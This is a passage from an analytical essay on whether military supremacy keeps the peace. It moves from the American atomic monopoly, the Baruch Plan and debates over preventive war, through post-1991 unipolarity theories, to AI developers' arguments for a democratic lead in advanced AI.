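Britain then used its navy to cut off Germany's imports, including food. Estimates of the resulting German civilian deaths range from about 400,000 to more than 750,000. Germany had started the fighting in the west, so the blockade does not prove that British supremacy had been a threat in peacetime. But Tirpitz had been right about what Britain could do. In 1907 Crowe had refused to rely on German promises for Britain's safety, however sincere they were, and German leaders had no better reason to rely on British promises.

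## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two atomic bombs, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. No other country had the weapon for the next four years. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953), the physicist who had directed the bomb's design, recalled an early impression that it might permanently end wars on the scale of the Second World War.

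Britain's lead at sea had lasted for generations, but informed Americans expected their atomic lead to be short. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's making. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might last as long as twenty years.

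The United States also had very few atomic bombs during its monopoly. The figures below come from declassified American records and later estimates of the Soviet stockpile.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 |

Even in 1948 the US Air Force had only about thirty bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, and a team of about forty men needed two days to assemble each bomb. The American armed forces had shrunk from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. Planners in Washington assumed that if war came, the Soviet army would overrun most of western Europe even if the United States dropped atomic bombs on Soviet cities.

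### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer had drafted much of an earlier version, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium supplies to the plants that made explosive material, and would license and inspect everything else. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because it had to know more than any government to recognise cheating. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

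Baruch told the commission that "weight of metal" never preserves peace for long. But his plan still relied on one body having a decisive lead. Unlike peace through dominance, it would give that lead to an institution that no single state owned.

Most of the disagreement over the Baruch Plan was about the order of its steps. The nations would first agree on the control system, put it into effect and set the punishments for breaking the rules. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over the remaining technical knowledge. Baruch made all of this subject to American "constitutional processes", so the Senate could have refused at the end. He also insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

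Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order five days later. Every country would sign a ban and destroy its bombs within three months, while negotiations on control continued. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. If the United States went first, it would give up its main counterweight to the Soviet army with no way to detect a secret bomb project. If the Soviet Union went first, it would open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs and could decide that the controls were not yet adequate. This is Fearon's problem of the missing sheriff again. The authority would have been the sheriff, so that the two sides did not have to rely on trust, but they had to trust each other to set it up.

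On 24 July Gromyko rejected the plan in a closed meeting. Within a day the United States set off its fifth atomic bomb, in a test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which follows the Soviet reading, gives as a main objection that the authority would decide by majority vote, and that the United States could count on the majority. The objection was accurate. When the commission voted in December, ten of its twelve members supported the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

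Baruch's clause on the veto made agreement harder and added little to enforcement. If a great power had seized the plants on its territory, the others could have stopped it only by going to war, which they could have done with or without a vote. But dropping the clause might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

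### Russell's ultimatum

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, went to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War. An editors' note from McMaster University (2019) shows that by August 1945, before Japan surrendered, he was arguing for imposing a world government. His fullest early statement was "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in October 1946. Five American periodicals had refused it, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in the catalogue of his letters.

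Russell argued that only an international government with a monopoly of serious weapons could end great wars. He thought that if the Soviet Union would not join, the West should press it to, even at the risk of war, because the Soviets would almost certainly give way. He also considered letting one nation dominate, as Rome had dominated the Mediterranean. He thought America had no wish to do this, but wrote that he would enthusiastically welcome a world government under American leadership.

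In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), the philosopher Ray Perkins sorted Russell's statements by whether he called for war outright or only if the Soviet Union refused a demand, and by whether he expected it to refuse. Perkins found that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly proposed an ultimatum and expected Moscow to accept. In December 1947 Russell said that the Western countries should form an alliance and invite the Soviet Union to join it or face war. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce", and thought that if it refused, the world might survive the war, provided the West acted soon.

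In February 1948 the Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Russell grew less hopeful. In March he offered no opinion on whether the Soviet Union would comply. In May he wrote privately to an American, Walter Marseille, that Communism must be wiped out and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. That November he told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet policy did not change, the choices were war before Moscow had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, and he denied it.

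In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". A year later Marseille published Russell's letter to him. In a 1959 BBC interview Russell said the story was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it, though he had thought the Russians would probably give way. He said he had denied it because his memory failed him. Perkins, who writes sympathetically in a journal devoted to Russell, considers the denials accurate if "preventive war" means an unconditional attack. But he doubts that Russell forgot, since Russell had publicly admitted in 1951 that he once hoped to move Moscow by threats. He suspects Russell, by then a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons, wanted to draw attention away from the letter.

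Perkins's distinctions are fair to Russell, who did not want a war. They matter less in judging the policy, because a government that issues an ultimatum has to decide what to do if it is refused. Russell saw this, telling the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He was asking the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm and make war, but Stalin would have had to trust the West to ask for nothing more.

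### Burnham's empire and Orwell's replies

James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist who had worked for the wartime intelligence service, wanted the United States to keep its atomic monopoly permanently. *The Struggle for the World*, published in March 1947, starts from the claim that if two powers had atomic weapons, each would have to try to strike first. Each leader would know that the other could destroy his country without warning, and that the other had the same fear. Two holders, Burnham wrote, would be like "a grenade with the pin already pulled". He dismissed the idea that fear of retaliation would keep the peace, because he thought fear made people use force.

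He concluded that there had to be an absolute monopoly on atomic weapons. Destroying all the bombs would not help, since the same science would be used to build them again. An international commission would only be a committee of states that kept their own power. He admired the ideal of world government but thought nobody could build one in the few years available. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had the industry, scientists and population to hold a monopoly, so the world had to choose between them.

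Burnham wanted a "world empire", which he defined as a dominant state set up partly by coercion, "quite probably including war, but certainly threat of war". *James Burnham*, a biography from Cornell University Press, describes it as a "soft" empire in which other nations would keep their own institutions under American leadership. But Burnham also sketched a surprise atomic attack on Moscow, the Caucasian oil fields and a dozen or more other targets. Internet-in-a-Box's *James Burnham* quotes a passage in which he openly says that the empire would replace the balance of power.

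Burnham's book came out the same week that President Truman promised to help Greece and Turkey resist Communism, and *Life* magazine printed a thirteen-page condensation. Reviewers found weak points. Howe (1947), then a young Trotskyist, asked who belonged to the "we" that had to keep the bomb. The Harvard Crimson's *The Bookshelf* pointed out that the whole argument depended on the United States keeping its monopoly, which Burnham could only wish for. The Spectator's *Marxism and the Atom* (1948) was suspicious of any argument that left the reader with "only alternatives".

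George Orwell had been criticising Burnham since 1944. His essay *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, first published in 1946 and reproduced by The Orwell Foundation, attacked the belief that politics is only a struggle for power. Newsinger's *‘The Lesser Evil’* (2016) describes Orwell's 1947 review of *The Struggle for the World*. Orwell granted that if the only choice were between Russian and American domination, Europeans might have to accept America's. But he doubted that these were the only options, because he thought the great powers might be too frightened of atomic weapons ever to use them, and the Soviet regime might become more liberal within a generation.

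Later that year, in a contribution to the *Partisan Review* series *The Future of Socialism*, Orwell wrote that an American attack before the Russians had the bomb "would solve nothing". He argued that it would remove the Soviet danger, but new empires would rise, with new rivalries and more bombs. He also thought a country with any trace of democracy would find such a crime hard to commit. Orwell wrote as a socialist who hoped for a united socialist Europe. In 1949 he gave a British government propaganda office the names of people he considered too sympathetic to Moscow for it to employ.

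The Soviet Union and the United States both had atomic bombs from 1949, and neither attacked the other, an outcome Orwell had thought possible. Burnham's reasoning still had some merit. It resembles Fearon's case of two rivals who each gain a large advantage by shooting first, and in the early 1950s bombers parked in the open gave both sides a similar temptation to strike first. That temptation weakened once each country had missiles in submarines and underground silos that no first strike could destroy.

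Another of Burnham's claims was wrong when he made it. He wrote that a country with the only atomic weapons would need "an insane leadership" to launch general atomic destruction, because it would have no rival bomb to fear. But the only government that had used atomic weapons, the United States, did so when no other country had them. Burnham was, however, describing destruction on a much larger scale than in Japan.

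### What the United States got from its monopoly

The bomb was not much use in negotiations. At a conference in London in September 1945, Molotov teased the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, about whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing important. A year later Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Between 1945 and 1948, while only the United States had atomic bombs, he brought Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia under Communist rule.

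In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. These were the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. In July he told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. American and British aircraft supplied the city by air instead. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, and the flights continued until the end of September, carrying about 2.3 million tons of cargo in all.

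American atomic power did not deter the Berlin blockade, but it may have limited it. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down, and Stalin had reason to avoid a war in which only the United States had atomic bombs. Winston Churchill said in March 1949 that without the American bomb Europe would already have become Communist. Historians have since found little evidence that Stalin intended to invade western Europe, so the monopoly may have deterred an attack that he was not planning. The monopoly did reassure western European governments, which formed NATO with the United States in April 1949.

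Even Britain was unwilling to rely on the American monopoly. A 1946 American law cut off the exchange of atomic information with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. According to the notes in McMaster University's *Volumes of The Collected Papers of Bertrand Russell*, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a few colleagues secretly authorised a British bomb in January 1947. Burnham had ruled Britain out as an independent atomic power, but it tested its own bomb in 1952. To keep the monopoly Burnham wanted, the United States would have had to stop its friends as well as its enemies from building bombs.

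The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The bomb copied the American design, which Soviet spies had helped to obtain. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought the most likely date was mid-1953, and some people in Washington had been counting on a few more years of monopoly.

### Preventive war after the Soviet test

Under Powell's condition for preventive war, an early attack is worthwhile only if the war isn't too destructive. Suppose America's chance of winning would fall from nine in ten to one in two if it waited. The shift is 0.4, so attacking early makes sense only if the war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of what the two sides are fighting over. American planners expected Soviet troops to occupy western Europe, which the United States would then have to bomb and reconquer. On those assumptions, the war would have destroyed much of what it was meant to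 protect.

In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. It expected about 2.7 million deaths and a 30 to 40 per cent cut in Soviet industrial capacity. But it concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, would not seriously slow the Soviet army's advance into western Europe, and would seem to most Soviet citizens to confirm their government's propaganda.

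In April 1950 a group under Paul Nitze at the State Department finished NSC-68, a secret review of strategy for Truman. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. NSC-68 rejected preventive war, one of four courses it considered, partly because the attack would probably fail to defeat the Soviet Union and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It left open pre-emption, a first strike if a Soviet attack was about to come. It also recommended a large military build-up, and American defence spending more than tripled within three years.

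In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval, although the United States had about sixty times as many atomic bombs as the Soviet Union. A Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, lists the new Soviet bomb among the reasons to expect the Americans to stay out. The United States intervened, and more than two million people died in the war. Because American superiority had not prevented the war, some officials began to argue publicly for a larger one.

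On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Americans would then be "the first aggressors for peace", a title he called proud and popular. The State Department disowned the speech, and Truman rebuked him. A week later the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, after he told a newspaper that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. He added that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

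In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg used declassified papers to show that these two men were less isolated than the rebukes suggested. He found that the idea of acting before the lead disappeared was widespread in the air force and that senior civilians took it seriously. Fear of the shifting balance also affected ordinary policy. Officials avoided risks in the first years after the Soviet test because they thought the United States was too weak for a general war. By 1953, with far more weapons, they were readier to threaten a wider war over Korea. Trachtenberg does not claim that any president came close to ordering a preventive attack.

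### A wasted chance, or a narrow escape?

Some people have since concluded that the United States wasted a chance for lasting peace. Dialogue Review, a business magazine that draws on Bostrom's work, says Washington could have made itself a singleton in this period, either by attacking or by leading a world government, and that the second course had a fair chance of working. It also raises the question of whether an AI system with a similar lead would hesitate as the United States did.

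This account overstates the American arsenal of 1946, which took some years to reach the size it assumes. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, when its monopoly was safest, and by the time it had 170 the Soviet Union had tested its own. A successful attack would have set back the Soviet programme but not removed the scientists or the knowledge, so the United States would have had to occupy or inspect an enormous country indefinitely.

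The argument for an ultimatum was stronger than it looks now. Suppose, for illustration, that a war in 1948 would have killed 10 million people and a later war between two atomic powers 300 million. If there was an even chance that Moscow would refuse an ultimatum, issuing one would kill 5 million people on average. If it also removed any risk of the later war, it would save lives on average whenever that risk was greater than about one in sixty, and many sensible people in 1948 thought the risk was far higher. But if Orwell was right that new rivals would soon make a great atomic war just as likely as before, those deaths would have been for nothing. The argument depends on whether one victory would have ended the danger, which nobody could have known beforehand.

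The great powers have avoided nuclear war since 1949, which counts against Russell's and Burnham's forecasts but doesn't prove that the risk was small. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close enough to war that luck may have played a part in avoiding it.

Truman rejected preventive war in public and in private, and he moved the bomb from military to civilian control, so people who draw the opposite lesson, that the argument for peace nearly produced a catastrophic war, overstate how near the government came. But the argument did persuade people who were not warmongers by temperament, such as Russell. In April 1948 Churchill told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany or "raze their cities". The military case was also so weak that opponents of preventive war never had to rely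 on the moral objection alone. Nobody can say what Truman would have done if the Harmon committee had told him that 133 bombs would win a war against the Soviet Union.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, came nearer to that position, with more than a thousand bombs. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring Moscow might force Americans to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers to imagine that they had won such a war, leaving a great area from the Elbe to Vladivostok full of starving people, with no government or communications. He asked them what the civilised world would do about it. By the end of that year his government had formally ruled out preventive war.

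## The United States as the only superpower after 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States gained the supremacy that Burnham had wanted for it, without the war he had been willing to risk. No other state had comparable forces or could send such forces across the world. (Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has since written hopefully of an "eternal 1991".) American officials had to decide whether to try to keep this position and how to justify it.

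### The claim in official words

In February 1992 the Pentagon circulated a secret draft of its Defense Planning Guidance, which tells the armed forces what to prepare for. A recipient leaked it, and The New York Times' *Excerpts From Pentagon's Plan* (1992) made long passages public. The draft's main objective was "to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival" as dangerous as the Soviet Union had been. To do this, the United States would stop any hostile power from dominating Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union or the Middle East and its surroundings, because controlling one of these regions could support a bid for global power.

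Besides relying on force, the drafters wanted to convince potential competitors that their legitimate interests were safe under American leadership, and to give the advanced industrial nations enough of what they wanted that they would not challenge it. This is close to Powell's finding that war is least likely when benefits match power. But the drafters also wanted to deter competitors from "even aspiring to a larger regional or global role", and the industrial nations among them were American allies. The draft opposed "European-only security arrangements" that might weaken NATO.

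White House and State Department officials called the Pentagon's draft "dumb", and Senator Joseph Biden criticised its "Pax Americana" thinking, according to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), which presents the declassified versions. A Pentagon spokesman said in *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy*, a newspaper report of the time, that the department only wanted to prevent "a hostile superpower". Officials then removed the sentence about a new rival and replaced "preeminent responsibility" with "U.S. leadership", but they kept most of the ideas. Zalmay Khalilzad, whose office wrote the draft, recalls in The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?* that the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, told him, "You've discovered a new rationale for our role in the world". The United States already had that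 role and was looking for a reason to keep it, so Cheney was not a neutral judge of the rationale, though it could still be right.

Ten years later, George W. Bush made the claim openly to graduating army officers. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002), he said America intended to keep "military strengths beyond challenge", which he thought would make arms races "pointless" and leave the great powers to compete in trade and other peaceful ways. He also said America had "no empire to extend or utopia to establish". That September, *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002) made this policy, stating that American forces would be strong enough to dissuade adversaries from a build-up aimed at "surpassing, or equaling, the power of the United States".

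Bush's doctrine offered peace among the great powers, but it also announced wars against weak states and terrorists. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long," he told the officers. The strategy accepted acting first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an enemy's attack. The administration called this pre-emption, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* points out that Bush was claiming a right to disarm enemies who might threaten America in the future. That is preventive war, which Eisenhower's government had ruled out in 1954.

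The second Trump administration prefers "peace through strength", a phrase that Ronald Reagan made popular. Its National Security Strategy of November 2025 lists this among its principles, on the ground that opponents who are sufficiently deterred will not threaten American interests. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 has the phrase in its title. But the 2025 strategy also blames earlier policymakers for seeking permanent American domination of the whole world, and it promises to stop other powers from achieving such domination. It keeps the older ambition for the Western Hemisphere, where it wants to restore American pre-eminence. (The State Department revived the Latin label for Pax Silica, its partnership with allies on AI supply chains.)

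Bush's prediction about arms races was wrong. China has raised its military spending every year since the mid-1990s, and its stock of nuclear warheads has more than doubled since 2019. American strength did not make this buildup seem pointless to Chinese leaders, who had watched what American forces could do in Iraq.

### Wohlforth's argument

Wohlforth set out the academic version of the idea in 1999. He argued that the United States led in every component of power, by so much that no other state could expect to match it for decades. Wars for leadership of the international system require at least two contenders, he reasoned, and only the United States remained of the two that had qualified in 1990.

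He then argued that no other major power could adopt a policy that required beating the United States, and that none would want to attract its "focused enmity". The burden of forming an alliance against it would be too great, so most states would do better to side with it. Geography helped the United States, as it had helped Britain, because an ocean separates it from the other strong states. A country in Europe or Asia that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours long before it could threaten America.

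Finally, Wohlforth thought that the United States had both the means and the motive to maintain alliances that calm local disputes, and that no one would doubt who would win a quarrel in which it took sides. Japan would not need to arm against China, or Germany against Russia. Like Fearon's sheriff, the United States can keep the peace this way only if it stays involved.

The claim that a single superpower prevents great-power war is true almost by definition, since such a war requires at least two great powers. Evidence is needed on whether unipolarity lasts and whether it makes other countries more peaceful. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023) argued that the world was still neither bipolar nor multipolar, although the American lead had shrunk. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most American military commitments abroad,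 critics objected that a country can be a great power without leading in technology, as Russia and Austria-Hungary were in 1914. By that standard, China is already a great power, so unipolarity can't explain the recent peace between China and the United States.

### Why a sole superpower keeps fighting

Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, accepted most of what Wohlforth said about the strongest states. In *Unrest Assured*, he considered the other states, dividing them into major powers, which can deter even the United States, and minor powers, which cannot. In practice, the major powers are the states with nuclear weapons.

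A minor power on bad terms with the United States, perhaps because Washington backs its local rival, could have turned to Moscow during the Cold War. With only one superpower, it has no sponsor strong enough to protect it, and the nuclear states are already safe and have little reason to risk defending it. It also cannot be sure what the United States will do, because little restrains a sole superpower. So it arms itself, and the best protection is a nuclear weapon. The United States demands that it stop, because a nuclear-armed opponent would be almost impossible to coerce or overthrow. If the minor power gives in, it will certainly not get the weapon, while fighting leaves it some chance. The United States, in turn, has a reason to attack before the weapon is ready.

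This can happen even if the United States only wants to keep things as they are, which Monteiro calls defensive dominance. Such wars are more likely under offensive dominance, in which the United States tries to change borders, alignments or the distribution of power in its own favour. He classes American policy in the Middle East from late 2001 to 2005 as offensive. The remaining choice, withdrawing from other regions altogether, would keep the United States out of most wars, but he expected it to produce wars among the states in those regions.

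Iraq fits the theory well. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 because he misjudged what Washington would accept, and a coalition led by the United States drove him out. His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country already had nuclear weapons. Libya gave up its own programme at the end of that year, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. His fall can only have strengthened the lesson that a state without nuclear weapons is vulnerable.

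Monteiro also expected Iran to keep pursuing a nuclear capability, and the United States to use force if necessary to prevent it. In June 2025 American bombers struck Iran's main nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Russia and China had close ties with Iran but did not fight for it.

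On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. No other major power fought to defend Venezuela. The country had no nuclear programme, so Monteiro's main path to war doesn't explain the raid. His account of offensive dominance fits better, since the aim was to change who governed a hostile state and whose side it was on. The theory explains little about why this happened in 2026 and not ten years earlier, though Monteiro never claimed that it could predict particular wars.

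### Counting the wars

To support his case, Monteiro counted the years in which great powers were at war with other states, and found that the sole superpower was at war far more often than earlier great powers. The table gives his figures, followed by two recalculations.

| Period | States counted | Years at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Eight great powers | 143 of 791 (18%) |
| 1946–1989 | United States and Soviet Union | 14 of 88 (16%) |
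| 1990–2011 | United States | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| 1946–1989 | United States alone, in Korea and Vietnam | 13 of 44 (30%) |
| 1990–2011 | United States, leaving out the fighting after Baghdad and Kabul fell | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The Cold War figure is low partly because it includes the Soviet Union, which rarely fought another state openly. Compared with its own Cold War record alone, the United States was at war about twice as often after 1990, rather than nearly four times. Wohlforth (2012) pointed out that after the first few weeks, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were fights against insurgents alongside a recognised local government, which he thought a theory about relations between states had trouble explaining. The last row leaves out those years, and without them the United States was at war as often as the great powers before 1945.

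That objection weakens Monteiro's theory but does less to support the claim that American dominance is peaceful. An Iraqi killed in Baghdad in 2006 did not die in a war between states, but he would probably have lived if the United States had not invaded in 2003. Wohlforth himself estimates that the two counterinsurgencies caused well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. By Monteiro's method of counting, the United States was at war for 23 of the 32 years up to its withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021.

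Brown University's Costs of War project, whose researchers are critical of these wars, estimates that the fighting directly killed about 176,000 people in Afghanistan and about 300,000 in Iraq. Some 7,000 of the dead were American soldiers. The project estimates that all the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. These wars can be attributed to American dominance only in part. The United States invaded Afghanistan because al-Qaeda had attacked it from there, and a less dominant country might have done the same. The United States invaded Iraq without having been attacked from there.

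Wohlforth gave another answer, that Monteiro had measured the wrong thing. He called unipolarity "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." and argued that by the number of wars, the number of deaths, or a person's risk of dying in organised violence, the years since 1990 were the safest since the modern state system began. He conceded that his own theory had not explained peace among the major powers without assuming that the United States chose to stay involved, and that it had barely covered wars involving minor powers. But he thought "war-prone" was a strange description of a period when one country did most of the fighting.

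The data supported his claim when he wrote it. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that counts deaths in armed conflict, recorded about 12,000 battle deaths worldwide in 2005. But it counted more than 200,000 in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and a civil war was devastating northern Ethiopia. In 2024 it counted about 129,000, in 61 conflicts involving at least one state, then the most such conflicts since its records begin in 1946. The average person's risk of being killed in armed conflict was still a small fraction of what it had been in the worst years of the Cold War, such as 1950.

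The low point of 2005 also leaves out much of what happened under American supremacy. In 1994, when the American lead was enormous, extremists in Rwanda murdered perhaps 800,000 people in about a hundred days, and no outside power stopped them. The war in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which drew in armies from several neighbouring countries, killed far more people through hunger and disease than in battle from 1998 to 2003. Wohlforth had said that his argument "applies with less force" to quarrels between regional powers and small states without close American ties. That exception covers Rwanda, Congo and Ukraine. He therefore defended a much narrower claim than "dominance brings peace", and people who quote his argument in speeches usually drop the exception.

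### What else could have kept the great powers at peace

The great powers last fought one another in 1945, or in 1953 if China counted as a great power when it fought the United States in Korea. The peace between them was therefore at least 38 years old when the Soviet Union fell, and it has lasted 35 years since. American supremacy after 1991 cannot explain how it began. Mueller (2020) notes in *“Pax Americana” Is a Myth* that by May 1984 European countries had already largely kept the peace with one another for longer than at any time since the Roman Empire.

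Nuclear weapons are the strongest of the rival explanations. They existed for nearly the whole period, and every state that might count as a great power either has them or is protected by an ally that does. Unlike Wohlforth's theory, they also explain why the United States invaded Iraq but has not attacked North Korea since it got the bomb. But they don't prevent every war between states that have them. India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil area of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons. Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons mattered much even in the Cold War, because historians searching the Soviet archives have found no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

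Trade has a worse record of preventing war. Europe's economies were closely tied together when war broke out in 1914, and gas sales to Germany did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. Trade gives governments something to lose, but it can't be enough on its own to prevent war.

Democracies have rarely if ever fought each other, which may help explain why France and Germany are at peace. But this can't explain the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union or China. Monteiro adds that if democracy made countries peaceful in general, the democratic United States should have fought less after 1990, when there were more democracies than ever.

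Mueller attributes the peace to a change in attitudes toward war. Before the First World War, respectable writers in Europe and America praised war as noble, manly and cleansing, and afterwards hardly anyone did. He blames Hitler alone for the Second World War in Europe, and thinks Japan had learned too little from the first war because it had taken little part in it. In his view, democracy, trade and international institutions spread because people had turned against war, and most of this would have happened without the United States. He works at the Cato Institute and Ohio State University, and concludes, in line with Cato's position, that the United States needs no large standing forces.

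Mueller's explanation is open to doubt because it has to set aside the largest war in history as an exception. He also wrote in September 2020 that fears of an assertive Russia were "overdrawn". Twelve days after his article appeared, Azerbaijan went to war with Armenian forces over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and in February 2022 Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine. Neither was a war between great powers, and even Russia's government would not call its invasion a war, which perhaps counts in his favour. But aversion to war did not restrain Vladimir Putin, and it may not restrain other rulers either.

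These explanations are compatible, and the record is too short to separate their effects. The nuclear explanation is the hardest to discard because it fits the years both before and after 1991.

### Does the peace follow American effort?

In *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Fettweis tested whether American power kept the peace. If it did, there should be more conflict when the United States did less, and the calmest regions should be those where it did most. He found no such pattern. The United States cut its military spending by roughly a quarter in the 1990s and withdrew about two-thirds of its troops from Europe, yet conflict declined around the world. It spent much more after 2001 without any matching gain in peace. Conflict also declined in places where the United States had little presence. Fettweis suggested that one reason Americans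 go on believing in their influence is that people tend to overrate their own effect on what others do.

The test is strong evidence against the claim that a larger defence budget brings more peace, but weaker evidence against Wohlforth's argument. Even after the cuts of the 1990s, the United States outspent the next several countries combined and kept all its major alliances, so potential attackers had no reason to think that its protection had lapsed. Governments also spend more when the world looks dangerous, just as cities send more police to violent districts, and this could hide a real effect of spending on peace.

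Defenders of American primacy argue that it has prevented wars. Monteiro collects several of their warnings about withdrawal. The historian Niall Ferguson predicted "an anarchic new Dark Age". The political scientist Robert Lieber thought that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have strong reasons to get nuclear weapons. Michael Mandelbaum, also a political scientist, compared American power to a safety feature that "keeps countries from smashing into each other". Mueller complains that these defenders rarely examine carefully what would have happened without American dominance. He points out that nobody in France or Germany has wanted another war between the two countries since 1945, whether or not American soldiers were nearby.

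Some of the evidence for the claim that American dominance prevents war can be checked. South Korea and Taiwan both began secret nuclear weapons programmes during the Cold War, and both stopped under American pressure while depending on American protection. Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons within a few years but never did. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which had no American guarantee, but not Estonia or Latvia, which have one as members of NATO. Critics reply that NATO's expansion towards Russia helped to provoke the attack on Ukraine. If so, the guarantee protected NATO members but increased the danger to Ukraine.

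All of this supports the case for American alliances more than the case for American supremacy. A promise to defend Estonia needs forces strong enough to deter an attack, but not forces that no country could equal. The United States went on protecting West Germany through the 1970s and 1980s, when the Soviet Union was roughly its equal in nuclear weapons. Dominance may still make such promises easier to keep and to believe, and the allies' actions may soon show how much they relied on it. In June 2025, under pressure from Trump, NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. In recent polls, about seven in ten South Koreans have said their country should have its own nuclear weapons.

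## AI developers and the case for a democratic lead

Since 2024, people who build AI systems or invest in them have made a new version of the case for American primacy. They want democracies, led by the United States, to be the first to develop AI that outperforms human experts at almost everything, and then to stay ahead of China. Some expect this lead to deter war, as Wohlforth expected in 1999 that American power would. They worry about freedom as much as peace, because they think such AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

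### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on keeping future AI systems under human control at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until it fired him in April 2024. That June he published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. In one, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that those who first build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, will have "complete dominance over those who don't". He wanted the United States and its allies to secure a lead of about two years and then offer China a deal.

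Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a shorter case in the Washington Post the next month. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* quotes his warning that authoritarian governments would spend heavily to "catch up and ultimately overtake us". He asked for investment in cybersecurity and infrastructure, and for clear rules on exports and foreign investment. He wrote that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with no third option. The Spectator had distrusted Burnham's case for an American empire because it too offered only two options.

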